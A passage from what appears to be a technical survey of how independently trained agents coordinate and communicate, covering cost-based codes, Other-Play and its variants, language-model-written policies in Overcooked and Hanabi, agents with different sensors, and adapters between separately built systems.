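The other four codes cost 0.7, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3, so one code is best, and two designers who know the frequencies and costs can each work it out alone. In general, if a code gives the higher-cost of two signals to the more common of two meanings, swapping the signals lowers the code's cost by the difference in frequency times the difference in signal cost.

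The designers do not have to agree on how much cost matters. If a success is worth 1 and each unit of cost subtracts λ, the highest-cost signal, at 2 units, is worth sending when 2λ is below 1. Any two designers who set λ between 0 and 0.5 arrive at the same code.

The ambiguity returns when codes tie for the lowest average cost. If the signals cost 0, 1 and 1, swapping the signals for the two rarer meanings doesn't change the average, so two codes tie at 0.4. Strangers always understand each other on the common meaning but have only an even chance of using matching signals for the other two, so they succeed 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 of the time. If all the meanings are equally common, every code has the same average cost, however much the signals differ in cost.

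Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, tested the idea with five meanings and ten signals that required different amounts of energy. The meanings' frequencies were roughly 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09, so always naming the most common meaning would have scored 0.44. Five pairs trained on these frequencies alone scored 0.97 in self-play and 0.15 in cross-play. Five pairs trained with a penalty for energy use as well scored 0.97 in self-play and 0.58 in cross-play.

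So a single best code existed, but training often missed it. The swapping rule suggests why. The two rarest meanings differ in frequency by only 0.02, so a sender and receiver that swap the signals for these meanings lose almost nothing. To correct the mistake, both would have to change at once.

The same difficulty appeared when the signals were movements of a simulated body with many joints. Bullard and colleagues trained an outside observer on some senders and tested it on others that had trained separately. With two meanings, an observer given only the energy of each movement was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Its best result was 76 per cent with five meanings and 61 per cent with ten, compared with 44 and 34 per cent for always guessing the most common meaning. Observers given the whole movement usually did no better than that baseline. They could have worked out the energy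 from the movement, but they mostly failed to learn that energy was the relevant feature.

### Finding the symmetries automatically

Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, a method Bullard and colleagues published in 2021, deals with ties by finding the symmetries automatically. It first trains a set of agent pairs separately and keeps only the best tenth. For every two of the remaining pairs, it searches for a relabelling that turns one pair's policies into the other's. If it finds a close match, it treats the relabelled signals as equivalent. It then trains new pairs with Other-Play, using these relabellings as the symmetries, and repeats the process until cross-play matches self-play.

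In the task with ties, one signal had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. Each self-play pair chose one signal from each group, and the choices differed between pairs. After the method finds that the signals in a group are equivalent, the receiver learns to treat all four alike, so it no longer matters which one a stranger sends.

| Training method | All costs different: self-play | All costs different: cross-play | Tied costs: self-play | Tied costs: cross-play |
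|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play with the symmetries supplied | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Quasi-Equivalence Discovery | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Picking the best runs was enough when all the signal costs differed, because only one code can be best, but not when some costs were tied. The method also worked only with both unequal costs and unequal frequencies of meanings. With unequal costs but equal frequencies, the cross-play score was 0.20, the same as guessing. With unequal frequencies but no signal costs, it was 0.27, below the 0.44 from always naming the most common meaning. The 0.27 is probably due to training that rewards a receiver for giving each meaning its true probability. A receiver that does this while ignoring the message gives the right answer a probability of 0.28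 on average.

Bullard and colleagues warn that poor training runs can do more damage here than in self-play, because they can make the method treat signals as equivalent when they aren't. The approach also assumes that both designers know the same frequencies and costs. Two companies whose robots work in different places might rank the meanings differently, and their robots would then use different codes.

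### Designers still have to agree on the method

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best rule that independent designers could adopt. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a gap in the argument. They first defined the problem precisely and called it label-free coordination. Each designer receives the same task under randomly chosen labels and trains a team on it. One agent from each team then plays with agents from the others. The problem is to find the learning method that does best if every designer uses it.

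Other-Play can fail this test because a task may have several policies that score equally well on Other-Play's objective but are incompatible with each other. Suppose two agents each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. Each round, they earn 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating or both switching. If they don't, they have to guess again.

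Both plans earn 0.5 on average, because the first round averages zero and the half of pairs that match in it are certain to earn 1 in the next. The two plans therefore score equally under Other-Play, which learned both equally well in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments. But when an agent that repeats meets one that switches, every first-round match is followed by a miss, and the pair averages −0.5. If separate runs are equally likely to learn either plan, agents from different runs average zero, the same as if they guessed in every round.

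Treutlein and colleagues proved that a tie-breaking rule solves the problem. Each designer trains many policies with Other-Play, rates them with a function all the designers have agreed on, and keeps the highest-rated one. The paper's function was a neural network with random weights generated from a fixed seed. With up to 32 policies to choose from, agents that had not met scored close to the best possible together.

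They regard this solution as unsatisfactory. Designers who can agree on a random seed could just as well agree on a code. Some ties can be broken in a natural way, such as by repeating whatever worked, but in another of their games none of the best policies under Other-Play was a sensible choice for strangers. They suggest that designers should be able to share general ideas about training but no seeds, parameters or code, and admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

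Even this version of the problem assumes that everyone adopts the same general method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* found that Other-Play still works when implementations differ, but every agent in that study used Other-Play. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent paired with a self-play agent gets no reward, because the Other-Play agent pulls the lever worth 0.9 and the self-play agent pulls one worth 1.

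### Building a code during the conversation

Strangers can do more with free symbols if they have time to demonstrate what the symbols mean. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) distinguish between a code that agents carry over from training and one that they set up within an episode. In their game, a teacher and a student first see the same series of objects, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher then sees an object hidden from the student and sends one more symbol, and the student has to name the object.

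Agents trained normally can ignore the demonstrations and memorise a fixed code, which is useless with a stranger. Cope and Schoots prevented this by scrambling the channel during training. Channel permutation applies a new random substitution of symbols to each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. Suppose the student receives a 1 while both agents look at a ball, and a 0 while they look at a cube. If a 1 arrives later, the hidden object is the ball. In the next episode the symbols may be swapped, so the agents gain nothing by memorising them and have to learn how to teach and follow a code. The other technique, message mutation, replaces individual symbols at random, so the student has to notice which symbol actually arrived with each object.

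Both techniques improved success with strangers. Channel permutation is a form of Other-Play when the substitution covers all the symbols. Here it does help with free symbols, because the demonstrations come before the message that counts. An agent still needs a partner trained to teach or learn in this way, and a period when both see the same thing and know that they do. An agent sending an emergency message to an unfamiliar vehicle would have neither.

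### Larger groups of partners

Training agents in a larger group, to keep them from fitting one partner too closely, does not ensure that they can coordinate with agents trained separately. In the lever game, a hundred agents that train together all learn to pull the same lever with a reward of 1, and a hundred agents in another run probably settle on a different one. Hu and colleagues trained populations of agents for Hanabi and did not get high cross-play scores. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, since the approach was bound to fail in the lever game.

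Experiments on emergent communication also found that increasing the population size alone did little. In *Emergent Communication under Varying Sizes and Connectivities* (2021), Kim and Oh studied groups of up to hundreds of agents. As the groups grew, the agents' codes became less alike, although the agents still understood each other about as well. Groups whose members communicated only with their neighbours developed dialects. In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni and colleagues found that larger populations did not produce codes that generalised well, then tried imitation and voting among agents to make use of the extra members.

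The mix of agents and the way they train together appear to matter more than population size. In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (2022), Rita, Strub and colleagues gave agents different learning speeds and found that larger communities then developed more stable and more regular codes. In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (2023), Michel and colleagues divided a population into pairs of one sender and one receiver and limited how far agents adapted to those outside their own pair. The agents could then communicate with others they had never interacted with, and larger populations developed more regular codes. This fits the earlier account of co-adaptation, because a population in which every agent adapts freely to every other can behave like one large pair. However, the labels remain arbitrary even when the code is regular, and a population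 from another run would have its own.

Another approach trains one agent with many partners that learned separately and do not adapt to it. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in a lever game with a single pull, this agent can only spread its choices over the nine levers worth 1, so it matches its partner one time in nine. It does better only if the game lasts long enough for it to see its partner's choice and copy it.

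A well-known version, Fictitious Co-Play, uses partners saved at different stages of self-play, so the agent practises with beginners and experts. It performs poorly in the *Overcooked* kitchens that require agents to exchange information. Chirra and colleagues list cross-play scores of 13 or less in four of six such kitchens, and a best score of 46.

Practising with varied partners also helps less if the agent can't tell them apart. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied tasks in which the partner keeps moving out of view. They trained a network to generate new partners from recorded play, using what both agents could see so that different habits would not look alike. They also trained the agent to predict where an unseen partner was and what it would do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, their agent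 scored 249 in an open layout, compared with 166 for the best of six other methods. In the hardest layout, its lead was only 25 to 24.

### Partners that can adapt too

An agent that has only practised with rigid partners learns to follow. When its partner could also follow, the pair can miss a better convention that is available to them. In an early version of their work, Sriraman and colleagues compare the situation to two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others. The strangers try a few and settle on one that suits both.

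Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train an agent to behave in a similar way. The process has four steps:

1. Self-play produces a set of agents that each stick to one convention.
2. An algorithm tests these agents with one another and groups those with similar results. Each group counts as one convention.
3. New agents train with partners from some of the groups but never all of them, so each can adapt to a limited range of conventions.
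4. The final agent trains with the rigid agents and the adaptable ones.

The final agent doesn't know which kind of partner it has. It learns to try a more valuable convention first, see whether the partner follows it, and switch to the partner's convention if not.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a repeated matching game, a task where two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated workshop where two agents build an object with different tools. The table gives normalised scores for the versions in which every convention had a different value. "Best rival" is the highest score among seven other methods.

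| Task | Rigid partners: ConventionPlay | Rigid partners: best rival | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Workshop | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Trying out conventions takes time. With a rigid partner in the matching game, the ConventionPlay agent took three to six rounds to adopt the partner's convention, while most rivals took one to three. The delay did little harm in these tests. When all the conventions were equally good, trying to lead had less benefit, and with rigid partners ConventionPlay fell behind the best rival in the landmark and workshop tasks. The large difference with adaptable partners in the workshop task arose because the other agents and these partners kept waiting for each other to commit.

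All the partners were artificial, and the tasks had only a few conventions. A learned code can have millions of equally good versions, too many for any training population to include. An agent that meets such a code would have to work out its meanings one by one, as Cope and Schoots's student does.

### Programs written by language models

Programs written by language models now get the highest scores with strangers in several of these games. Chirra and colleagues gave each model a written description of the game, tools for writing and running code, and two hours. The model wrote a policy, tested it in self-play and revised it. It had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code, and the finished program played without the model's help. Each model did this in six separate sessions, each with differently worded instructions.

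The instructions required programs to work with strangers, so Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to test them with. The finished programs are much like what ConventionPlay learns. They signal a convention, check whether the partner is following it, and change their approach if it isn't.

The table gives cross-play scores in six *Overcooked* kitchens that require agents to share information. In the last two kitchens, the agents must form a convention during the game.

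| Kitchen | Self-play training | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | −81 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

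In the last kitchen, programs written by Claude Opus 5 still scored lower in cross-play (120) than in self-play (209). In the game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 with strangers, while Other-Play scored 4.8. When the game required players to remember cards, Other-Play scored zero and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9. Games between people averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25.

Results in Hanabi were more mixed. The best neural method scored 24.4 in cross-play, while programs from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored only about 19.5. But the neural method scored 4.4 with a bot that follows conventions written down by human players, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 without the model having seen those conventions. When the model was given a written description of them, its programs scored 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. An agent can therefore coordinate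 almost perfectly with separately trained copies and still play poorly with partners who follow human conventions.

Chirra and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They trained a neural network in self-play with an extra term that pulled its choices towards those of a program that followed the written conventions. The best of these hybrids scored 24.1 in cross-play and 22.0 with the bot. With other bots, which were trained on records of human games, it scored 21.8, compared with 19.7 for the best earlier method.

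### Does the success come from shared knowledge?

Programs written by the same language model might work well together because the model has memorised solutions to these games. Chirra and colleagues quizzed the models to check for this. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe what made them difficult, yet its programs beat every earlier method there. Both Claude models named all six, but none of the models tested could reproduce a layout exactly. The programs also did well in two kitchens that the researchers designed for the study. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

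Shared habits are harder to rule out, and the quiz did not test for them. When two options are equally good, two models trained on similar text may both pick the nearest counter or the first item in a list. Treutlein and colleagues had suggested that biases common to all designers, such as a preference for simple plans, could break such ties. The models also worked from the same description of each game, while Other-Play assumes that designers have no labels in common. The programs may have succeeded partly because this shared description made coordination easier.

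Common knowledge isn't sufficient. In another experiment, Chirra and colleagues told the same models to aim for the highest self-play score instead, and the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Their pretraining had not changed, so the compatibility in the main experiment also depended on the instruction to look for choices that a stranger would make. It depended on ability too, since weaker models wrote programs that did worse with strangers.

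Chirra and colleagues paired programs from different language models. In all the kitchens and versions of Yokai tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method had in cross-play, though some scored noticeably lower than the same programs did in self-play. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best combination. The quirks of one company's model can't explain the mixed pairs' success, but knowledge that both models took from human writing might. The researchers leave open how much that knowledge contributed.

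The source of the agreement may matter less with a human partner, because people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. The bots in the Hanabi tests followed or imitated human play, but no people took part. Chirra and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence that agents coordinate safely or effectively with humans.

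## Agents with different sensors and networks

Most of the agents described so far had the same kinds of sensors and networks as their partners. Machines from different makers often don't, so a message can arrive intact and still fail because the sender and receiver categorise the world differently. Justus (2026), in *Grounded Communication Policies in Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of one agent that perceives colour and another that perceives shape. Before they can coordinate on an object, they have to establish which colour and shape belong to it.

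Joint training can only find a link that already exists between two agents' categories. Suppose the agent that sees shapes has to choose between a ball and a cube, and its partner sends a symbol for the target's colour. If 90 per cent of balls are red and 90 per cent of cubes are blue, the receiver can learn to pick the ball for red and the cube for blue, and it will be right 90 per cent of the time. If colour and shape are unrelated, the symbol still stands for a colour, but the receiver can only guess the shape.

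### Comparing two networks' internal spaces

A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers. Comparing two networks' lists entry by entry makes no sense, because the lists may differ in length and their entries don't correspond. Representational similarity analysis, the usual measure of how alike two networks are, compares distances instead. Researchers show both networks the same images and measure, within each network, how far apart every pair of images is. They then rank the pairs from closest to furthest and calculate how well the two rankings agree. With n pairs and no ties, the formula is

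ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two networks. A score of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a score near 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

Two networks might place a white cat, a black dog and a white truck at different distances from each other. A network that sorts mainly by kind of object might put the cat and dog 0.2 apart, the dog and truck 0.8, and the cat and truck 0.9. One that sorts mainly by colour might put the cat and truck 0.1 apart, the dog and truck 0.7, and the cat and dog 0.8. The cat and dog are the closest pair in the first network and the farthest apart in the second, the reverse is true of the cat and truck, and the dog and truck rank second in both. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1.

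The score measures how similarly two networks organise images, so it can't show whether two agents use the same code. Two copies of one network score 1 even if their agents attach opposite meanings to every symbol.

### Unlike agents that train together

Joint training can cope with large differences between agents. *Learning Efficient Diverse Communication for Cooperative Heterogeneous Teaming* (Seraj, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Heterogeneous Policy Networks, or HetNet, for simulated robot teams in which some members have no sensors. In one task, scouts look for a spreading fire and direct blind firefighters to it. Each type of robot has its own encoder, which turns its internal state into a string of bits, and its own decoder, which turns incoming bits into numbers it can use. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together, using the Gumbel-Softmax to pass gradients through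 the bits, so the bits become a common format.

HetNet teams put out the fire in 46 steps on average, while the best of four earlier methods took 248. The advantage was much smaller in the other tests. When blind robots had to capture prey that others had found, HetNet took 10.0 steps and the best earlier method took 10.8. With identical robots, they took 8.3 and 9.0 steps. The fire and capture results come from versions of HetNet that exchanged ordinary numbers, but a version with 64-bit messages did just as well in the capture task, at 9.9 steps.

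Agents with different senses can also learn a code together. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026), a sender heard a sound that stood for one of six shapes, such as a heart or a star, and a receiver had to find the matching picture. The two could exchange binary messages for up to ten turns. Both agents in a comparison pair used sound. The table gives the best test accuracy for each message length, and the receiver's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy (zero when the receiver is certain).

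| Bits per message | Sound to picture: accuracy | Sound to sound: accuracy | Sound to picture: uncertainty | Sound to sound: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 70% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 81% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 83% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 85% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

With five-bit messages, the mixed pair was 17 points behind. With ten or more bits, it almost caught up, although its receiver remained less certain. Pitzer and Mihai argue that the mismatch between the senses acts like noise on the channel, so the agents need longer messages. Capacity alone can't have been the problem, since three bits are enough to name six shapes. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because the sound-only pair dropped from 87 to 82 per cent when its messages got longer.

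The sender's messages also partly reflected how it perceived its input. Low-pitched sounds tended to produce similar messages, even though pitch was unrelated to the shape and the receiver saw only pictures.

Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, started from the practical case of two robots from different companies that need to refer to the same object. They took seven vision networks already trained by other groups, which differed in architecture, training images and whether they had learned from labelled pictures. They froze these networks and added small trainable layers for sending and receiving messages. Each message was a list of 16 or 64 numbers, and the receiver had to pick the target from 64 images.

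With 64-number messages, pairs with the same vision network reached 98.6 per cent accuracy and pairs with different networks reached 99.2 per cent. When all seven networks trained as one group, they averaged 98.2 per cent across all pairings. With 16-number messages, pairs with different networks did slightly worse, at 95.3 per cent compared with 99.3 per cent for pairs with the same network. The similarity of two networks' representations did not correlate significantly with accuracy or learning speed. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that networks trained to recognise objects extract comparable features whatever their design. The slowest learner was a network originally trained on different images from those in the game, and it was slow even when paired with a copy of itself.

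### Where the differences still matter

These scores are for new photographs of familiar categories. Mahaut and colleagues also tested the agents on kinds of image the game had never included, without further training. A random guess would be right 1.6 per cent of the time.

| Test images | Same vision network | Different vision networks | Group of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
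| 52 new categories | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| Scenes | 100% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Celebrity faces | 98.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| Low-resolution photographs | 80.5% | 25.8% | 27.8% |

Results varied widely between pairs, especially in the group of seven. On average, though, different networks communicated about as well as identical ones on familiar categories and much worse on faces and blurry photographs. Mahaut and colleagues guess that faces were harder because different networks are less likely to settle on the fine visual details that distinguish one face from another. Two robots could therefore pass every joint test and still misunderstand each other when something unfamiliar appears.

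Differences also matter more when no shared reward or error signal ties the agents together. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, studied this with the Metropolis–Hastings captioning game. Two agents see differently cropped versions of the same photograph. The speaker proposes a caption c\* of five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which start with no meaning. The listener writes its own caption c and checks how well each caption fits what it sees, h. It accepts the proposal with probability

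r = min(1, p(h|c\*) / p(h|c))

If the proposal fits better than the listener's own caption, the listener always accepts it. If it fits only a quarter as well, the listener accepts it a quarter of the time. The listener then trains on whichever caption it kept, and the agents swap roles.

The rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical method that draws samples by proposing candidates and accepting or rejecting them. The aim here is to find captions that suit both agents' views. The full ratio is

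[p(h|c\*) × p(c\*|s) × q(c|s)] / [p(h|c) × p(c|s) × q(c\*|s)]

where s is what the speaker sees, p(c|s) is how probable a caption ought to be given that view, and q(c|s) is how probable the speaker actually makes it. If p and q are equal, the speaker's terms cancel and the listener can decide without any access to the speaker's network. The assumption is poor at first but improves. Scores for p and q had a correlation of about zero before training and about 0.77 by the end.

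Ochiai and colleagues tried three pairings of frozen vision networks. The table shows how often one agent could match the other's messages to images when choosing from ten options, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. "Shared messages" is the number of symbol sequences that both agents used for the same ten or more test images.

| Vision networks | Representational similarity | Finding the message for an image | Finding the image for a message | Shared messages |
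|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.000 | 92.3% | 75.5% | 77.7 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.417 | 87.6% | 62.0% | 47.3 |
| Different families | 0.074 | 59.0% | 35.5% | 11.0 |

The moderately different agents had fewer shared messages than the identical agents, but each was about as specific. The most dissimilar pair had only a few, and these were vague. A typical message covered images with about 21 kinds of object, compared with nine or ten for the identical agents.

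Transfer between the two dissimilar agents was also uneven. Agent A used DINOv2, the network common to all three pairings, and agent B used a masked autoencoder. Given an image, A found the right message from B 70.3 per cent of the time, while B found the right message from A only 47.7 per cent of the time. The code followed A's way of grouping images more closely than B's. Part of the gap probably arose because B was worse at reading messages in general, since it was right only 53.4 per cent of the time with its own. The gap disappeared when the agents had to find the image for a message. Each result is an average of only three runs.

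The listener's check was essential. In the moderately different pairing, agents that accepted every proposal agreed with each other but ended up with only three or four distinct messages, compared with about 91 under the normal rule. Agents that accepted proposals at random, but as often as under the normal rule, did no better than chance at finding the image for a message.

Similarity therefore mattered here but made no clear difference in Mahaut and colleagues' experiment. The absence of a shared error signal may explain the different results. Message capacity may also explain them, because five symbols from a vocabulary of 100 carry much less information than 64 continuous numbers. Three pairings are too few to separate these explanations.

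### Meeting a new partner

Pitzer and Mihai took the sender that had learned to describe sounds to a receiver that saw pictures, and paired it with a receiver from the sound-only pair. Although both agents now worked with sound, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 9.2 per cent, no better than guessing. They then trained the new pair together.

| Training epochs with the new receiver | Accuracy with the old receiver | Accuracy with the new receiver |
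|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

The sender adapted quickly but gradually lost its old partner. At 15 epochs it could communicate fairly well with both.

A newcomer can also do all the adapting. Mahaut and colleagues added an agent with a different vision network to a trained pair or group, froze the existing agents' communication layers and trained only the newcomer's. When messages contained 64 numbers, every newcomer reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, and learned faster than the whole group could have developed a new code. Four networks not used in the earlier experiments exceeded 95 per cent from the first epoch. These results are encouraging for the two companies' robots, but the group has to make its agents available for the newcomer's training. A newcomer that sends messages also learns from error signals that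 pass back through the group's networks.

Agents can succeed together while giving the same signal different meanings, which leaves a newcomer with contradictory examples. *Successful Misunderstandings* examined this by putting two agents in separate rooms, an extreme case of different perception. The agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver sees no light and opens or closes a switch. The right action earns both agents 1 and the wrong one −1, but neither agent sees what happens in the other's room or knows which action goes with which light.

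Suppose the switch should be closed for red and open for green. These two agents always succeed:

| Agent | Signal sent for red | Signal sent for green | Action on receiving x | Action on receiving y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | Opens | Closes |
| B | y | x | Closes | Opens |

A sends x when the light is red, and B correctly closes the switch. But if A received x, it would open the switch. A third agent should close the switch if x came from A and open it if x came from B, so no single meaning of x works with both. Graesser and colleagues' pairs, which developed a separate code for each direction, had the same problem.

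*Successful Misunderstandings* repeated the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned the maximum average reward of 1.00, but the receiver did what the sender would have done with the same signal only 49 per cent of the time. In about 40 per cent of the repetitions the two always agreed, and in another 40 per cent they never did. When a third agent joined, the average reward was still only 0.80 after 10,000 more rounds. Groups that started with shared meanings recovered, but those that started with opposite meanings did not.

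It was important that every agent interacted with every other. Three agents that all interacted from the start agreed 98 per cent of the time and earned a reward of 0.99 after a fourth joined. In another group of three, two agents did not interact at first. This group also earned 0.99, but its reward dropped to about 0.7 when those two began to play together, and another 10,000 rounds did not restore it.

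### Difference or separate training?

How much these results apply to independently built machines depends on what one designer still controlled.

| Study | How the agents differed | What stayed under one controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seraj and colleagues | Sensors and possible actions | Networks, message format, reward and joint training |
| Pitzer and Mihai | Sound or pictures | Networks, channel, reward, joint training and retraining with the new partner |
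| Mahaut and colleagues | Vision networks from other groups | Communication layers, channel, training images and shared error signal |
| Ochiai and colleagues | Vision networks | Text networks, vocabulary, images and learning rule, but no shared reward or error signal |
| *Successful Misunderstandings* | Separate rooms | Learning rule, shared reward and choice of partners |

Ochiai and colleagues' experiment compares the two causes most directly, because some of its agents communicated while others rejected every proposal and so learned alone. It therefore covers all four combinations of alike or different agents learning together or alone. The table shows the share of correct answers when an agent had to find the image that matched its partner's message.

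| Vision networks | Learned together | Learned apart |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 75.5% | 9.6% |
| Same family, different sizes | 62.0% | 9.8% |

Training agents separately did far more damage than making them dissimilar. Agents with identical networks that learned alone performed at chance, while even the most dissimilar agents that learned together scored 35.5 per cent. In Pitzer and Mihai's swap, too, a sound sender did well with a picture receiver it had trained with but failed with a sound receiver it hadn't. Mahaut and colleagues' vision networks had also trained separately at first, but this did little harm once the communication layers trained together, so the code is the part agents most need to learn together.

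Differences in sensors and networks hardly affect how well separately trained agents communicate when they first meet, because their arbitrary codes have already reduced success to chance. The differences matter when someone tries to fix the mismatch between the codes. A trained converter can relabel one system's symbols as the other's, but it can't give the receiving system a distinction that its sensors or network don't make.

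### Limits that simulations leave out

All five studies used simulations or stored images and sounds, so messages arrived instantly and intact. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) reports that wireless links between robots typically lose 5 to 30 per cent of packets and add delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds.

Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, ran networks trained centrally in simulation on five real robots that exchanged latent messages. They first tested the wireless link with five small computers placed 2 to 10 metres apart. With default settings and 200 messages per second, only 44 per cent of messages arrived. By default, the sender transmits a separate copy to each recipient and the hardware retries up to seven times, which congests the channel. Broadcasting a single copy with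 fewer retries delivered about 84 per cent within 20 milliseconds and lost the rest. The real robots also didn't all act at the same time, as they had in training, which could put them in situations they had never encountered.

The effect of a poor link depends on the task. Bansal and Gangwani simulated four agents that had to follow hand-written directions from a coordinator. The agents reached 96.7 per cent of their targets with a perfect link, 65.8 per cent with a delay of 500 milliseconds, and 10.0 per cent when four out of five messages were lost. Sending every message twice raised the last figure to 21.9 per cent. When the bandwidth collapsed completely, the agents reached 3.6 per cent, the same as with no communication. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) reports that, under milder conditions, a learned code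 kept 85 per cent of its normal performance with a fifth of packets lost, and 85 to 92 per cent with delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds.

Limited bandwidth can also cut a message off partway. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, trained agents to send messages whose first part is useful without the rest. This made performance more reliable at the tightest bandwidth limits. But more bandwidth doesn't always help. In one of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, with two-bit messages, a hand-designed sender scored 1.000 and a learned sender scored 0.482, no better than sending nothing.

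Small numerical differences between machines can break a learned code even when every bit arrives. The clearest measurements come from learned video compression, where an encoder and decoder train together much like a sender and receiver. Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026), in *MLVC*, used a leading system to encode a video on an Apple chip and decode it on an Intel chip, and the picture was completely corrupted. The encoder and decoder have to calculate the same probabilities to unpack the data. A tiny difference can make the decoder look up the wrong table entry, and each wrong value then spoils later frames.

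Chips round numbers and approximate functions in different ways, and compilers vary the order of additions. *Streamable Neural Video Compression* (2026) explains that even two Nvidia chips of the same generation can produce different results, because the software library chooses different algorithms for them. *Towards Reproducible Learning-based Compression* (2024) measured maximum differences of only about 0.0000005 for one pair of Nvidia chips and 0.000008 for another. Pärnamaa and colleagues avoid the failure by transmitting the critical values, so that the two sides don't have to calculate them separately. This makes the video files larger.

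Such errors would barely affect a single message between agents that exchange continuous numbers. But when agents choose between symbols that are almost tied, a rounding difference can change the choice. This happens in language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that one model, always choosing its most probable next word, produced different text depending on the type and number of chips and how many requests it handled at once. The paper recommends 32-bit arithmetic for reproducible results. These measurements don't compare software versions, but a new compiler or library can change the same calculations, so updating one machine could alter a communication code that previously worked.

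## Adapters between separately built systems

When nobody can retrain two finished systems together, someone may still be able to train a component that goes between them. An adapter converts one system's internal representation into a form the other can use, while both systems stay as they are. The general form is

y ~ p(y | x, f(h))

Here h is the sender's internal state and f is the adapter. The receiver combines f(h) with its own input, x, and its unchanged network assigns a probability to each possible output y.

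Suppose the sender's network computes 2 when it sees a ball and 5 when it sees a cube, while the receiver's network computes 10 for a ball and 4 for a cube. The adapter f(h) = 14 − 2h converts the sender's numbers into the receiver's. To find it, the designer needs paired data, meaning both networks' numbers for the same ball and the same cube. Without pairs, f(h) = 2h looks just as good because it also produces only 4s and 10s, but it swaps balls and cubes. If the sender computed 2 for both objects, no adapter could recover which one it had seen.

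Connecting six systems directly takes 6 × 5 = 30 one-way adapters, because each system must receive messages from the five others. They could instead use a common space, a single format that every system converts to and from, which takes 6 encoders and 6 decoders. Adding a seventh system would take 12 more pairwise adapters, but only one more encoder and one more decoder with a common space. However, a common space requires converting every message twice, and anything it cannot represent is lost.

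Engineers have tried adapters with vehicles, mobile networks and language models. The vehicles and phones in these studies send messages made of numbers, which get their meaning from training on a task. Researchers in those fields seldom call this emergent communication.

### Vehicles that share what they see

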